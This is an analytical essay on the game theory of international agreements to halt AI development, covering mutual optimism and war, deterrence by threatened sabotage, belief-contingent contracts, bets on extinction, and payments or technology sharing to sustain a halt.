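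Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, then tried to prove that optimism on both sides can't cause war between rational states with a common prior. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die in private, and the higher number wins. They play only if both agree, and each pays a small fee to play. Bob won't play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees to play, Alice's 4 can at best tie, and she refuses. Bob reasons the same way, so he also refuses with a 4. A 5 can then at best tie, so both refuse with a 5, and then with a 6 for the same reason.

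This reasoning works because each player learns something from the other's willingness to play. If the players have different priors, they may learn nothing from it. Suppose Alice thinks a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, Bob thinks it has a 70% chance of landing tails, and neither has private information. Bob's willingness to bet tells Alice nothing new about the coin, so they bet. Fey and Ramsay accept that some pairs of different priors could produce war in their model.

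Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, raised a different objection to the theorem, which assumes that either state can impose a settlement, even on an opponent that prefers war. They used a more standard model, in which one state makes a final offer and the other accepts it or fights. The state making the offer doesn't know whether its opponent is strong or weak.

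Suppose a strong opponent would win 70% of the time and a weak one 40%, and fighting would leave each side worse off by a tenth of the prize's value. A strong opponent then accepts no less than 0.6 of the prize, while a weak one accepts as little as 0.3. The first state does best to offer 0.3 if it thinks the opponent has less than a 60% chance of being strong. In this model, war happens exactly when the first state is optimistic enough to make that offer and the opponent is in fact strong, and so has good reason to be optimistic too.

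Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, replied that only one state in that model has private information, so the optimism isn't mutual. If both states have private information and either can start a war, one optimistic state is enough to create a risk of war. They compare this to an office shared by two students, where a light in the window shows that at least one of them is in, but not that both are.

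Most of this dispute is about private information, and none of it rules out war between states with different priors. Such states can't avoid fighting by reasoning about what the other must know.

### When one state fears the project itself

Two governments could agree exactly on who would win a war and still disagree about whether to start one. A state that expects its rival's AI to cause extinction compares an attack with waiting, and it may find waiting worse even if it expects the attack to go badly. Attacking is better than waiting if:

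chance of ending the project × (catastrophe estimate × loss from catastrophe + loss from coming second) > cost of attacking

The illustration below applies this condition to the earlier example, where a catastrophe lowers a state's payoff by 200. Coming second lowers it by 25, from the 65 a state gets under mutual restraint to the 40 the loser gets. Suppose the rival will come first unless someone stops it, and a successful attack leaves the attacker as well off as mutual restraint would, apart from its losses in the attack. The chances of success and these losses are invented.

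| Attack | Chance of ending the project | Cost to the attacker | Lowest estimate that justifies it, from fear of catastrophe alone | Lowest estimate if the attacker also fears coming second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 25% | 5 | 10% | Any |
| Missile strike | 50% | 25 | 25% | 12.5% |

A state that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and fears only catastrophe would launch the cyberattack but not the missiles. If it also fears losing the race, it would rather launch the missiles than wait, though it would try the less drastic cyberattack first. A state that puts the risk at 1% would never attack out of fear of AI, but it might still sabotage a rival to avoid losing the race.

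The expected harm from the missile strike is equivalent to a 12.5% chance of a war as bad as the AI catastrophe. If that chance were 25%, even a state that also feared coming second would strike only if it put the risk of AI catastrophe above 37.5%. These figures also apply only if success is permanent. A rival can rebuild a data centre, so an attack that only delays the rival is worth less.

The target would judge the attack by its own 1% estimate of the risk. At that estimate, the attacker would expect to lose only 2 from the project but 25 from attacking it, so the danger can't explain the attack. The target will probably conclude that its rival is using extinction risk as a pretext for holding it back, and will respond as it would to any other aggression.

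Yet states that disagree in this way can still reach a deal. Suppose the target puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and loses another 50 if missiles destroy its project. Racing under the threat of a strike is then worth about 57 to the target, compared with 65 if both states halt. Striking is worth only 7.5 to the other state, which puts the risk at 20% and would also get 65 from a halt. Both therefore prefer the halt, even though the target thinks the danger is tiny.

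Fearon makes a similar point about preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one. The prospect of a shift in power doesn't explain such a war by itself, because the rising power could offer concessions to avoid it. But the declining power can't be sure the rising one would keep its promises once it was stronger. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down for this reason. A government about to build superintelligence could promise not to dominate anyone, but nobody could hold it to that promise afterwards. A halt that both sides can verify avoids this problem by preventing the shift.

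### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A threat might bring about such a halt without an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. The paper presents MAIM as a way to deter dangerous projects, not as a call to attack them.

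*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how threats could escalate, from cyberattacks and tampering with AI models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Sabotage might never happen if governments policed themselves to avoid provoking it. The report describes this as a possible default outcome, but with great uncertainty about how likely or stable it would be. In a Lawfare interview with Hendrycks, the presenter gave fear of a rival's domination and fear of losing control of AI as two motives for such sabotage. These are the two losses in the condition above, so a state doesn't need a high estimate of catastrophe risk to take part in sabotage.

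*Against racing to AGI* objects that if AI projects become hard to sabotage by cyberattack, the threat will depend on missiles and the arrangement will become unstable. In the example, the target would hold back only if it expected an attack to have at least a 40% chance of ending its project. A cyberattack with a 25% chance wouldn't be enough, so the other state would have to threaten something more likely to start a war.

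It is also hard to know when to act, because a project approaches superintelligence gradually and mostly out of sight, whereas a nuclear attack is obvious. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Kreps writes that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure how far their rivals have got. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a mistaken belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon could lead to an attack. Covert sabotage is also hard to attribute, so it is hard to deter with threats of retaliation.

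Disagreement about catastrophe risk makes it more likely that a state will cross a rival's red line without knowing that the line exists. Even if both states have perfect intelligence about a project, the one that considers the risk low may see an ordinary product, while its rival sees stopping the project as the last chance to prevent extinction.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the practical question is which measures would make those threats more stable. This is a good reply to people who would prefer a world without threats, but a weaker one to the objection that nobody can tell when a project has become dangerous, because stable deterrence needs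 both sides to recognise when that has happened.

### Fearon on AI and nuclear weapons

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability that nuclear weapons create. A disarming first strike would need thousands of steps to go right, with no realistic way to test them together. The defender could add decoys, hide its weapons or deliver them by other routes, such as smuggling. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon therefore thinks that the prospect of a rival developing AGI first doesn't justify an intense arms race or a preemptive attack.

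This argument addresses the fear of coming second. It doesn't address a government's fear of losing control, because Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that become a threat in their own right. In the example, if a state with a 20% estimate came to accept second place, it would no longer launch missiles but would still launch the cyberattack.

He also warns against imagining an AI that can do anything physics allows. He writes that the only rational response to such an AI would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. His warning about unlimited threats is fair, but a government can believe there is a 20% chance of losing control of AI without believing that AI could do anything.

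### Whether threats can replace a shared estimate

In the example, a state that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% gives way if an attack has a 40% chance of ending its project, while a state that thinks catastrophe is impossible gives way at 41%. Their estimates of AI risk hardly affect the decision, because each state is responding to its rival's threat. In principle, a threat can produce restraint without agreement about the danger.

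But the threat has to be believable. If a successful attack would leave the attacker worse off than waiting, the target can ignore the threat. The target may also misjudge whether its rival would be better off attacking, because it assumes the rival worries as little about AI as it does. Fearon showed in 1995 that announcing a willingness to fight doesn't help, because a state that would never fight has the same reason to announce it. More convincing signals, such as mobilising troops, are costly and can themselves start a war.

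If his 2025 argument is right, persuading the high-estimate state that second place is tolerable makes a missile strike less likely, but it also removes the only threat strong enough to hold back the low-estimate state, which would then keep racing.

A higher estimate of AI risk can make a government's threats more believable. Fearon's 2025 chapter compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can prevail even if it is weaker. A government that expects AI to cause extinction cares a great deal, so the fear that weakened its position in the peaceful bargaining of the first section could strengthen it in a crisis. But the low-estimate state may not believe the fear is real, and both sides could keep raising the risk until a war begins.

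Threats can also destroy trust between governments that agree about AI. Suppose both put the risk of catastrophe at 20%. In the earlier example, each would hold back voluntarily if it thought the other was at least 34% likely to do the same. One government thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is sincerely afraid and would keep a halt, and a 40% chance that the rival only wants an advantage and would cheat. It then learns that the rival has sabotaged one of its projects. If a sincere rival would do this 30% of the time and an opportunist 90% of the time, the chance that the rival is sincere falls to 33%. That is below the 34% threshold, so the government races even though both wanted restraint.

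Defending against sabotage can do similar damage. Mueller lists hardening and hiding AI facilities among the ways to discourage an attack. But hiding a facility also makes it harder to inspect, so a government that hides its projects for protection looks much like one that is cheating.

Miles Brundage, in the same collection, would tie threats to agreed rules. He sees a critical difference between a preemptive strike and a response to a state that has broken a well-defined safety standard. He would start with trade measures and chip restrictions, reserve military action for extreme cases, and also reward compliance. An agreed standard makes it easier for a state to know what will provoke an attack, and harder for its rival to pass off an ordinary power grab as a safety measure. The governments would still have to negotiate the standard, but one could accept it because it fears AI and the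 other because it fears what its rival would do without a rule.

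## Contracts that pay according to whose forecast proves right

When governments disagree about how likely a future event is, the disagreement can sometimes give them a reason to sign an agreement. Under a belief-contingent contract, the terms depend on whether the event happens. Each side accepts worse terms in the outcome it considers less likely than the other side does, in exchange for better terms in the opposite outcome.

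In the earlier example, the high-estimate state gave the warning sign a 32% chance of appearing, the low-estimate state gave it 20.6%, and the high-estimate state made a side payment of 19 in return for a halt. Suppose they replace that flat payment with one of 20 if the sign does not appear and 16 if it does. The high-estimate state then expects to pay about 18.7, and the low-estimate state expects to receive about 19.2. Both prefer this to a flat 19, although nobody has added any money.

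The gain is small, but a contingent payment can also make possible a deal that no fixed payment could. Suppose that, because of domestic opposition, the low-estimate state will now accept no less than 20 and the high-estimate state will now pay no more than 19. If the contract pays 24 if the sign does not appear and 8 if it does, the high-estimate state expects to pay 18.9 on average and the low-estimate state expects to receive 20.7, so both can accept. A bet on extinction itself would need a different mechanism.

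### From syndicates to sales contracts

The economist Robert Wilson worked out the general rule in *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), a study of groups that make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the proceeds. A division is efficient if no other division would help one member without hurting another. In each outcome, an efficient division makes this product equal for all members:

member's bargaining weight × probability the member gives to the outcome × value to the member of one more dollar in that outcome

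An extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. A member who thinks an outcome is more likely than the others do must therefore receive more money if it happens. Risk aversion limits the size of the bet, because each additional dollar lost hurts more than the one before.

David Lax and James Sebenius introduced the idea to negotiation teaching with *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), which treats different forecasts as a source of joint gains. The Harvard Program on Negotiation recommends contingent contracts because they let parties bet on their predictions and "live with" their differences.

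*Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* describes a company that negotiated with an artist over designs for sets of goods it would sell. The company offered a royalty, but the two sides eventually agreed on a fixed fee. The fee put the risk of poor sales on the company, which probably thought that risk smaller than the artist did and could bear it more easily. Hypothetically, if the company expects to sell 10,000 sets and the artist expects 4,000, a royalty of $5 a set would total $50,000 by the company's forecast and $20,000 by the artist's. Both would then prefer any fixed fee between those amounts to the royalty.

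The case also shows how contingent terms affect behaviour. A royalty might have tempted the company to market the sets less vigorously. The fixed fee removed that temptation but gave the artist no direct reward for extra care. An AI treaty has a similar problem, because a state that receives 24 if no warning sign appears and 8 if one does has a reason not to look for one.

Negotiators don't always think of such terms. *It's a Bet!*, a social psychology paper, argues that they are most likely to do so when they explore their differences thoroughly. The paper predicts that this will depend on balancing concern for the relationship with concern about accountability, which may be hard to do for a diplomat who answers to a suspicious legislature.

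### How an efficient agreement shifts weight

A treaty may last for years, and in that time many events will occur that the parties disagreed about beforehand. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies what an efficient joint policy does when such events occur. Its motivating example is two nations deciding whether to deploy an extremely powerful AI system together, but the mathematics applies to any policy that two parties choose jointly. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) lists treaties among the applications of this mathematics.

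If the parties share the same beliefs, a theorem by Harsanyi applies: an efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their interests, and the weights never change. Critch proved that the weights have to move when beliefs differ. After each observation, the policy multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened:

new weight = old weight × probability the party gave to the observation, rescaled so that the weights add up to 100%

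The policy also judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs.

Suppose the two states start with equal weights and the warning sign appears. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability of the sign gives 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16 and 0.5 × 0.206 = 0.103, which rescale to about 61% and 39%. A second independent sign of the same kind would move the weights to about 71% and 29%. If the first sign does not appear, the weights become about 46% and 54%.

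The weights are also shares of money if the states are dividing a fixed sum and each values a 1% increase in its share equally, however large that share already is. Wilson's rule then gives the high-estimate state 61% of the sum if the sign appears and 46% if it does not. Each state, judging by its own probabilities, prefers this to a guaranteed half.

Under the same rule, the weights would end at about 95 to 5 in favour of the high-estimate state if the evidence eventually proved that the danger was real, and at 55 to 45 in favour of the low-estimate state if it proved that there was no danger. The low-estimate state would therefore accept an almost total loss of influence in a case it considers 1% likely, in return for slightly more influence in the case it considers 99% likely.

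In Critch's proof, an efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of what each party expects to get, based on that party's own beliefs. A single decision-maker would maximise the same sum if it were unsure which party was right about the world, gave each party a probability equal to its weight, and wanted to serve whichever party was right. That decision-maker would update its probabilities by Bayes' rule, so the weights change in the same way.

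He uses the division of a cake to show why fixed weights fail. Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that a robot's sensors will show the cake as red, and Bob is 90% sure they will show it as green. An even split gives each of them 20. If Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 27. No robot that applied the same weights whatever it saw could give both of them that much.

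Critch acknowledges the theorem's limits. It assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. It doesn't determine the starting weights, and a policy that ignores one party completely can still be efficient. It also doesn't ensure that each party does better than it would without a deal, or that the parties report their beliefs honestly.

When the parties are states, the loser of a bet may also leave the treaty. The evidence that reduces the low-estimate state's influence also gives it some reason to stay. After two warning signs, its weight has fallen to 22, but its catastrophe estimate has risen to 14%, above the 8.5% at which it prefers restraint in the earlier example. After only one sign, it has already lost influence, but its estimate is only 3.9%, so it would still gain by cheating. A treaty that shifted weight quickly after early evidence would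 therefore need good enforcement when the low-estimate state was least convinced of the risk.

### When an offer to bet is itself evidence

Contingent contracts work this way when the parties have different priors. However, two traders will not choose to trade if they have common knowledge that they differ only in their private information. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved this in 1982, and Duffie (2014) summarises their theorem in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*.

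Suppose both states initially put the chance of the warning sign at 25%, and the high-estimate state then sees a confidential test result that raises its estimate to 32%. It offers a bet in which it receives 2.5 if the sign appears and pays 1 if it does not. The low-estimate state should refuse, even though it would expect to gain if the chance were still 25%. The other side would offer this bet only if it had learned something that put the chance above about 29%, and at any such figure the low-estimate state would expect to lose. The dice players in Fey and Ramsay's example refused to play for the same reason.

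The theorem applies to trades whose only purpose is to exploit a difference in information. Duffie notes that a trade can still make sense if one party wants to insure itself against a loss. A halt in AI development has a purpose of its own, so two governments with a common prior could still agree to one, though they couldn't profit by adding a bet to it.

Negotiators can get a rough idea of what kind of disagreement they have by seeing whether both governments still want to bet on the next test after checkable disclosures. If both do, they probably have different priors or want insurance. If one loses interest, private information was probably the reason for the bet.

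A proposed bet can also expose a false claim. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* says that a party whose promises are truthful should be happy to accept a contract that depends on them. A government that plays down AI risk in public while hiding alarming test results would have to turn down a bet that would be attractive if its public statements were true. But a refusal proves little by itself, because an honest government may dislike gambling with public money.

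### The objection that such agreement is spurious

Under the Pareto principle, economists usually count a deal as an improvement if everyone it affects prefers it, or at least nobody objects. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that such agreement does not count in a deal's favor when the parties' reasons contradict each other.

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a richer neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest want it because they expect the old way of life to survive, with a little more convenience. Mongin thinks an international body shouldn't treat this unanimous support as a reason to pay for the bridge. A memorial article, *Philippe Mongin*, gives a more worrying case, where two sides agree to go to war because both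 are confident.

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) describes the best-known example, a $100 bet between Wilson himself and the economist Joseph Stiglitz about the filling of a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure that it was natural down, and Wilson was 90% sure that it wasn't. They could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would have to pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to come out $35 ahead, even though together they were certain to lose $50.

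Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler argue in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014) that the problem arises because beliefs differ from tastes. A preference for apples over bananas can't be mistaken, but two people who give the same event different probabilities can't both be right. Suppose Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is one third, and they bet a dollar on it. Both expect to gain, but no single probability would justify both expectations.

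A deal passes their test if everyone involved prefers it given their own beliefs, and if they would all still prefer it under some single shared belief. The oil bet fails this test, but a start-up deal passes when the founder puts the chance of success at 90% and her investor puts it at 30%. Both would still want the deal if they shared either estimate.

### What can be said for letting people bet

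Duffie replies that if two investors know they disagree, want to trade anyway and harm nobody else, he sees no good philosophical ground for stopping them. He also doubts that beliefs and tastes can be separated. Suppose one government gives the warning sign a 20.6% chance but values money about 1.8 times as much if the sign appears, perhaps because it would then need to spend more on defence. It would accept the same bets as a government that gives the sign a 32% chance and values money equally in both cases, so an observer who sees only their choices can't tell which government holds the unusual belief.

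Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, offer a more formal reply. Suppose Cai shares Ann's view of the oil price but will be poor if the price stays low, while Djal shares Bill's view and will be poor if it rises. Ann can insure Cai, and Bill can insure Djal. Each pair agrees on the odds, so nobody should object to either deal. But all four people end up with exactly what they would have had if Ann had bet against Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. Crès and Tvede conclude that a regulator must allow the bet if it accepts three conditions:

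- It allows any trade that people with identical beliefs want.
- If it allows several such trades separately, it allows them together.
- If it allows two unrelated trades together, it allows each of them alone.

They prove that the only policy that meets all three conditions is to permit every trade the parties want. Gilboa and colleagues' test violates the condition about combining trades, because Ann and Bill do not both gain under any single probability, even though neither is betting against the other. This is a flaw, but a regulator might rather accept it than treat every wager as an improvement.

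For treaties, the best reply uses Mongin's own distinction between whether a unanimous decision is legitimate and whether a unanimous preference shows that an option is good. He thinks spurious reasons probably create some difficulty for democratic decisions, but not enough to call their legitimacy into question. By the same reasoning, two governments can legitimately bind themselves to a halt for incompatible reasons. But evidence that the halt is wise has to come from arguments about the danger itself, not from their signatures.

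Duffie's appeal to consent fits governments less well. He sets aside harm to third parties, but an AI treaty affects everyone. Governments also act for other people, and Gilboa and colleagues find the case for limiting bets strongest for institutions that manage other people's money.

### Whether a treaty that reduces danger is a bet

Gilboa and colleagues define a bet as something that only moves existing resources between people whose starting position doesn't depend on the event. A halt meets neither condition, because the states start from a race whose result depends heavily on whether AI is dangerous, and if AI is dangerous, the halt preserves things that the race would destroy.

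Their test can be applied to the halt in the earlier example. In a mutual race, each state expects a payoff of 70 minus 200 times the probability of catastrophe. Under a halt with a side payment of 19, the high-estimate state gets 46 and the low-estimate state gets 84. The table shows how much each state would gain over racing if both held the same estimate.

| Shared catastrophe estimate | Gain to the state that pays | Gain to the state that receives | Combined gain |
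|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| 12% | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| 2.5% | −19 | 19 | 0 |
| 1% | −22 | 16 | −6 |

Both states gain at any shared estimate above 12%, so the treaty passes. The test allows any shared belief, which can make it too easy to pass. Gilboa and colleagues admit that almost any deal would pass if one added an outcome in which the deal brings everyone eternal bliss. One of the governments already holds a belief that justifies the treaty, so the treaty passes without an invented outcome.

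*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) sets a stricter test, which requires every party to gain under every party's belief. The treaty fails this test whatever the payment, because at a 1% estimate the halt leaves the two states worse off by 6 in total.

Brunnermeier and colleagues ask whether a choice is better under every mixture of the parties' beliefs. The treaty is better if the risk of catastrophe is above 2.5% and worse if it is below, so their criterion does not settle the choice. They describe a similar case, in which Wilson thinks the pillow is probably poisonous and destroying it would bring a social gain of $100. The bet then creates value if he is right and wastes a good pillow if Stiglitz is right. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on their criterion to address which beliefs a planner should use when everyone's may be distorted.

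The treaty still differs from the original pillow bet, in which each man expected to profit at the other's expense. Here the high-estimate state thinks both sides gain, and only the low-estimate state thinks it is taking money from a frightened rival. The objection therefore has some force against the low-estimate state's reasons for signing, but much less against the treaty itself.

These tests also assume that each government has a definite probability in mind, which is doubtful for AI catastrophe. Gilboa and Samuelson suggest in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the shared-belief test may be too narrow for parties without firm probabilities.

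A contingent payment inside the treaty is harder to defend. Replacing the flat payment of 19 with 20 or 16 is a pure bet. It helps the payer only if the sign has more than a 25% chance of appearing, and the recipient only if it has less, so no shared estimate favours both. States that would have signed anyway are gambling with their citizens' money if they add this bet. The payment of 24 or 8 is different because the states wouldn't have signed without it. At a shared estimate of 20%, both governments still prefer the treaty with that payment to a race.

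## Paying for restraint when no one can collect after extinction

The contingent payments in the previous section depend on a warning sign that would appear while both governments still exist. A bet on extinction can't be settled that way. The side that predicts extinction must pay if humanity survives, but it can't collect if it is right, because nobody will be left to pay.

People can make ordinary bets about AI as long as the winner can collect. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet that the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three other people agreed to in August 2026. MacAskill's side wins $240,000 if US output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, and otherwise loses $60,000. His side should expect to profit if it puts the chance of such growth above 20%.

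### Paying the pessimist first

A bet on extinction can work if the person who doubts it will happen pays at the start. Caplan (2017) published the terms of his bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Caplan, an economist who finds this fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes the method as "The optimist prepays the pessimist" and reports a second bet on the same terms, in which he paid Greg Colbourn $250.

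The bet covers extinction but not every permanent loss of control. If AI took power and left some biological humans alive on Earth, Caplan would win.

Caplan regards the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030. If both men could lend or borrow at a real rate of 2%, Yudkowsky would expect to gain only if he put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above about 35%. But readers can infer little about his actual estimate from the terms, because he explained in a comment that he had lost two large bets in 2016 and was jokingly trying to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record to save the world.

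The same method works for the two states in the earlier examples. Suppose the high-estimate state promises to repay 100 if humanity survives. It puts the chance of survival at 80%, so it expects to repay 80, while the low-estimate state puts the chance at 99% and expects to receive 99. Ignoring interest, both expect to gain if the low-estimate state pays any sum between 80 and 99 today. If money earns 2% a year and the repayment is due in ten years, the range becomes 66 to 81.

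Another economist, Scott Sumner, commented on Caplan's announcement to ask how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the world ends either. He was right that the two are financially equivalent. This matters more for governments, because one that expects catastrophe can already sell long-term bonds to investors who don't, without involving its rival. Another reader raised the risk of default. The bet requires a borrower who expects the world to end, and such a borrower has little reason to save for the repayment.

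The larger problem with using the loan to buy restraint is that the money goes the wrong way. The low-estimate state is the one that needs a reason to halt, but it has to pay 80 to 99 first. If the world survives, it makes a profit whether or not it has halted.

### A payment that ends when either state races

Suppose the high-estimate state in the earlier payoff table makes regular payments to the low-estimate state, and the payments stop as soon as either state races.

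If an outside power could enforce the halt, any payment from 3 to 35 would still leave both better off than a mutual race.

Without enforcement, each state must also prefer keeping the agreement, which is worth 65 to each before the payment, to breaking it while the other keeps it:

- The low-estimate state would get 80 by racing alone, so the payment must be at least 15.
- The high-estimate state would get 42 by racing alone, so the payment can be at most 23.

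A payment of 19, the middle of this range, leaves each state only 4 better off than if it cheated. If its rival races, a state loses 12 by holding back, so it should keep the agreement only if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to do the same. Without any payment, the high-estimate state would need to be only 34% confident that its rival would hold back. The payment gives the low-estimate state a reason to comply, but it removes most of what the high-estimate state gains by complying.

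The range also narrows as restraint becomes more expensive. The table assumed that a halt costs each state 5 in delayed benefits. The payments that work at other costs are:

| Cost of the halt to each state | Payments that work with enforcement | Payments that work without enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 to 35 | 15 to 23 |
| 7 | 5 to 33 | 17 to 21 |
| 9 | 7 to 31 | 19 only |
| 15 | 13 to 25 | None |
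| 21 | 19 only | None |

Each extra unit that a halt costs the low-estimate state raises the minimum payment that state will accept by one, and each extra unit it costs the high-estimate state lowers the maximum that state will pay by one. A payment can shift the cost of a halt from one state to the other without reducing the total. In this example, a halt with a combined cost above 18 can't last without enforcement, however the states share that cost.

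Better inspection may be worth more than larger payments. At a cost of 15 each, a payment of 13 is enough to sustain the agreement if someone can prevent cheating, but no payment is enough without that enforcement.

### Paying later

The high-estimate state might prefer to promise the low-estimate state a payment in ten years, due only if humanity survives. This seems to take advantage of their disagreement while still compensating the low-estimate state. Under each state's own estimate of the risk from a race, a promise of 100 has an expected cost of 80 to the high-estimate state and an expected value of 99 to the low-estimate state. The gain of 19 comes entirely from their different beliefs.

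But the high-estimate state makes this promise in return for a halt, and the halt changes the odds of survival. If the halt removes all the danger, as the payoff table assumes, both states expect the payment to come due, so the promise costs the high-estimate state 100 and is worth 100 to the other state. If the halt removes nine tenths of the danger, their estimates of the risk fall to 2% and 0.1%. The promise then costs 98 and is worth 99.9, a gain of only 1.9.

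A weaker halt would preserve more of the gain, but the high-estimate state would have less reason to buy it. If the halt only halved the risk, the high-estimate state would pay at most 3 in today's terms without enforcement, while the low-estimate state would need 16, a gap too large to close by deferring the payment.

A deferred payment can also serve as insurance, even if the parties agree about the risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. But once one side had won, it would no longer have any incentive to share.

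If the payments are for a halt instead, a recipient whose payer defaults can start racing again. That threat depends on the recipient's remaining ability to race, so a state that relies on future payments will want to keep its chips and data centres intact. Keeping them also makes it easier for that state to cheat on the halt.

The payer may also delay because the recipient is already doing what the payer wants. Harstad (2013), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, studies this problem with tropical forests. A buyer who wants a forest conserved has no reason to pay while the owner leaves it standing. If the owner were certain to cut it down, the buyer would hurry to pay, but then the owner would hold off cutting and wait for the money. If each side's behaviour depends only on the current situation, neither can settle on one course, so the buyer sometimes pays in time and the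 owner sometimes cuts the forest first.

One of Harstad's examples is from the Solomon Islands, where villagers promised to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million local dollars. They received little of the money and killed as many as 900 dolphins.

This problem is less serious while a rival is racing, because the high-estimate state then has an urgent reason to pay. It matters once the rival has paused, or if the rival could start a dangerous project but hasn't. Harstad's result also requires that the buyer can avoid negotiating. If the owner could force the buyer to negotiate, they would agree at once, so a treaty that sets fixed payment dates and regular meetings should help.

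### Paying with technology

A state gives up less by sharing knowledge than by handing over cash, because it still has the knowledge afterwards. Suppose the high-estimate state shares medical and industrial technology that is worth twice as much to the recipient as the giver loses by sharing it. The high-estimate state will still give up at most 23, but the recipient now gains up to 46, so the range that works without enforcement widens from 15–23 to 15–46.

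The disadvantage is that nobody can take back shared knowledge. If 40% of the technology's value would remain useful to the recipient in a race, cheating becomes more attractive, and the smallest benefit that keeps the recipient in the agreement rises from 15 to 25. This is still within the wider range, but it would not be if sharing the technology cost as much as paying cash.

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager studied such exchanges in 2022 in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. In their model, the trailing state gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for coming first are high, this prevents a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A state close behind would rather try to win, and a leader far ahead has little to fear and so little reason to share.

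In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager find that sharing technology can persuade a rival not to race when cash payments can't. Suppose that a leader pays its rival to stay out of the race and keeps advancing itself. After five years, say, the rival will be too far behind to threaten anyone, and the payments will stop. The rival can foresee this, so it plans to start racing in the fourth year, while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and sees no point in paying that year, and the same reasoning rules out payment in every earlier year. Sharing technology instead keeps the rival close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise. Stafford and Trager also find that neither side needs perfect monitoring.

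These results apply less directly to a halt that binds both states. The deal in the model leaves the leader free to build the most dangerous technology, so it would not reassure a government that fears the technology in anyone's hands. And if both states stop, the gap between them need not grow, so a deal based on cash payments is less likely to break down in this way.

If the high-estimate state is behind, it may have little technology that the leader wants, but Aarne and Petrie note that it could offer other concessions to persuade an unwilling leader to join. Suppose that, in their model, the leader has an 80% chance of winning and values victory at 1.5 times an equal treaty. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, racing is worth 0.96 times as much as the treaty, so it would sign without concessions. If it puts the risk at 1%, racing is worth about 1.19 times as much, so the concessions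 would have to make the treaty about 19% more valuable to it.

### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager took the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first wanted a treaty that only stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. States without such weapons objected to a permanent division between those allowed to have them and everyone else, and several of them could have built a bomb within years. The final text gave them something in return in Article IV, where the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

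Historians disagree about whether this was a trade. Dane Swango argued in 2014 that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it also shared technology with states outside the treaty. But he acknowledged that non-aligned states, and even allies of the superpowers, said they could not join without receiving something. A clause can help win signatures even if one side never intended it as part of a trade.

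The United States had also used technology this way outside the treaty. Boston University's *Sarkar Publishes Journal Article on U.S. Nonproliferation Policy* reports that the historian Jayita Sarkar studied cases involving Israel and Egypt, India, and West Germany in which Washington offered technological help to stall nuclear proliferation. West Germany never built a bomb, but India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

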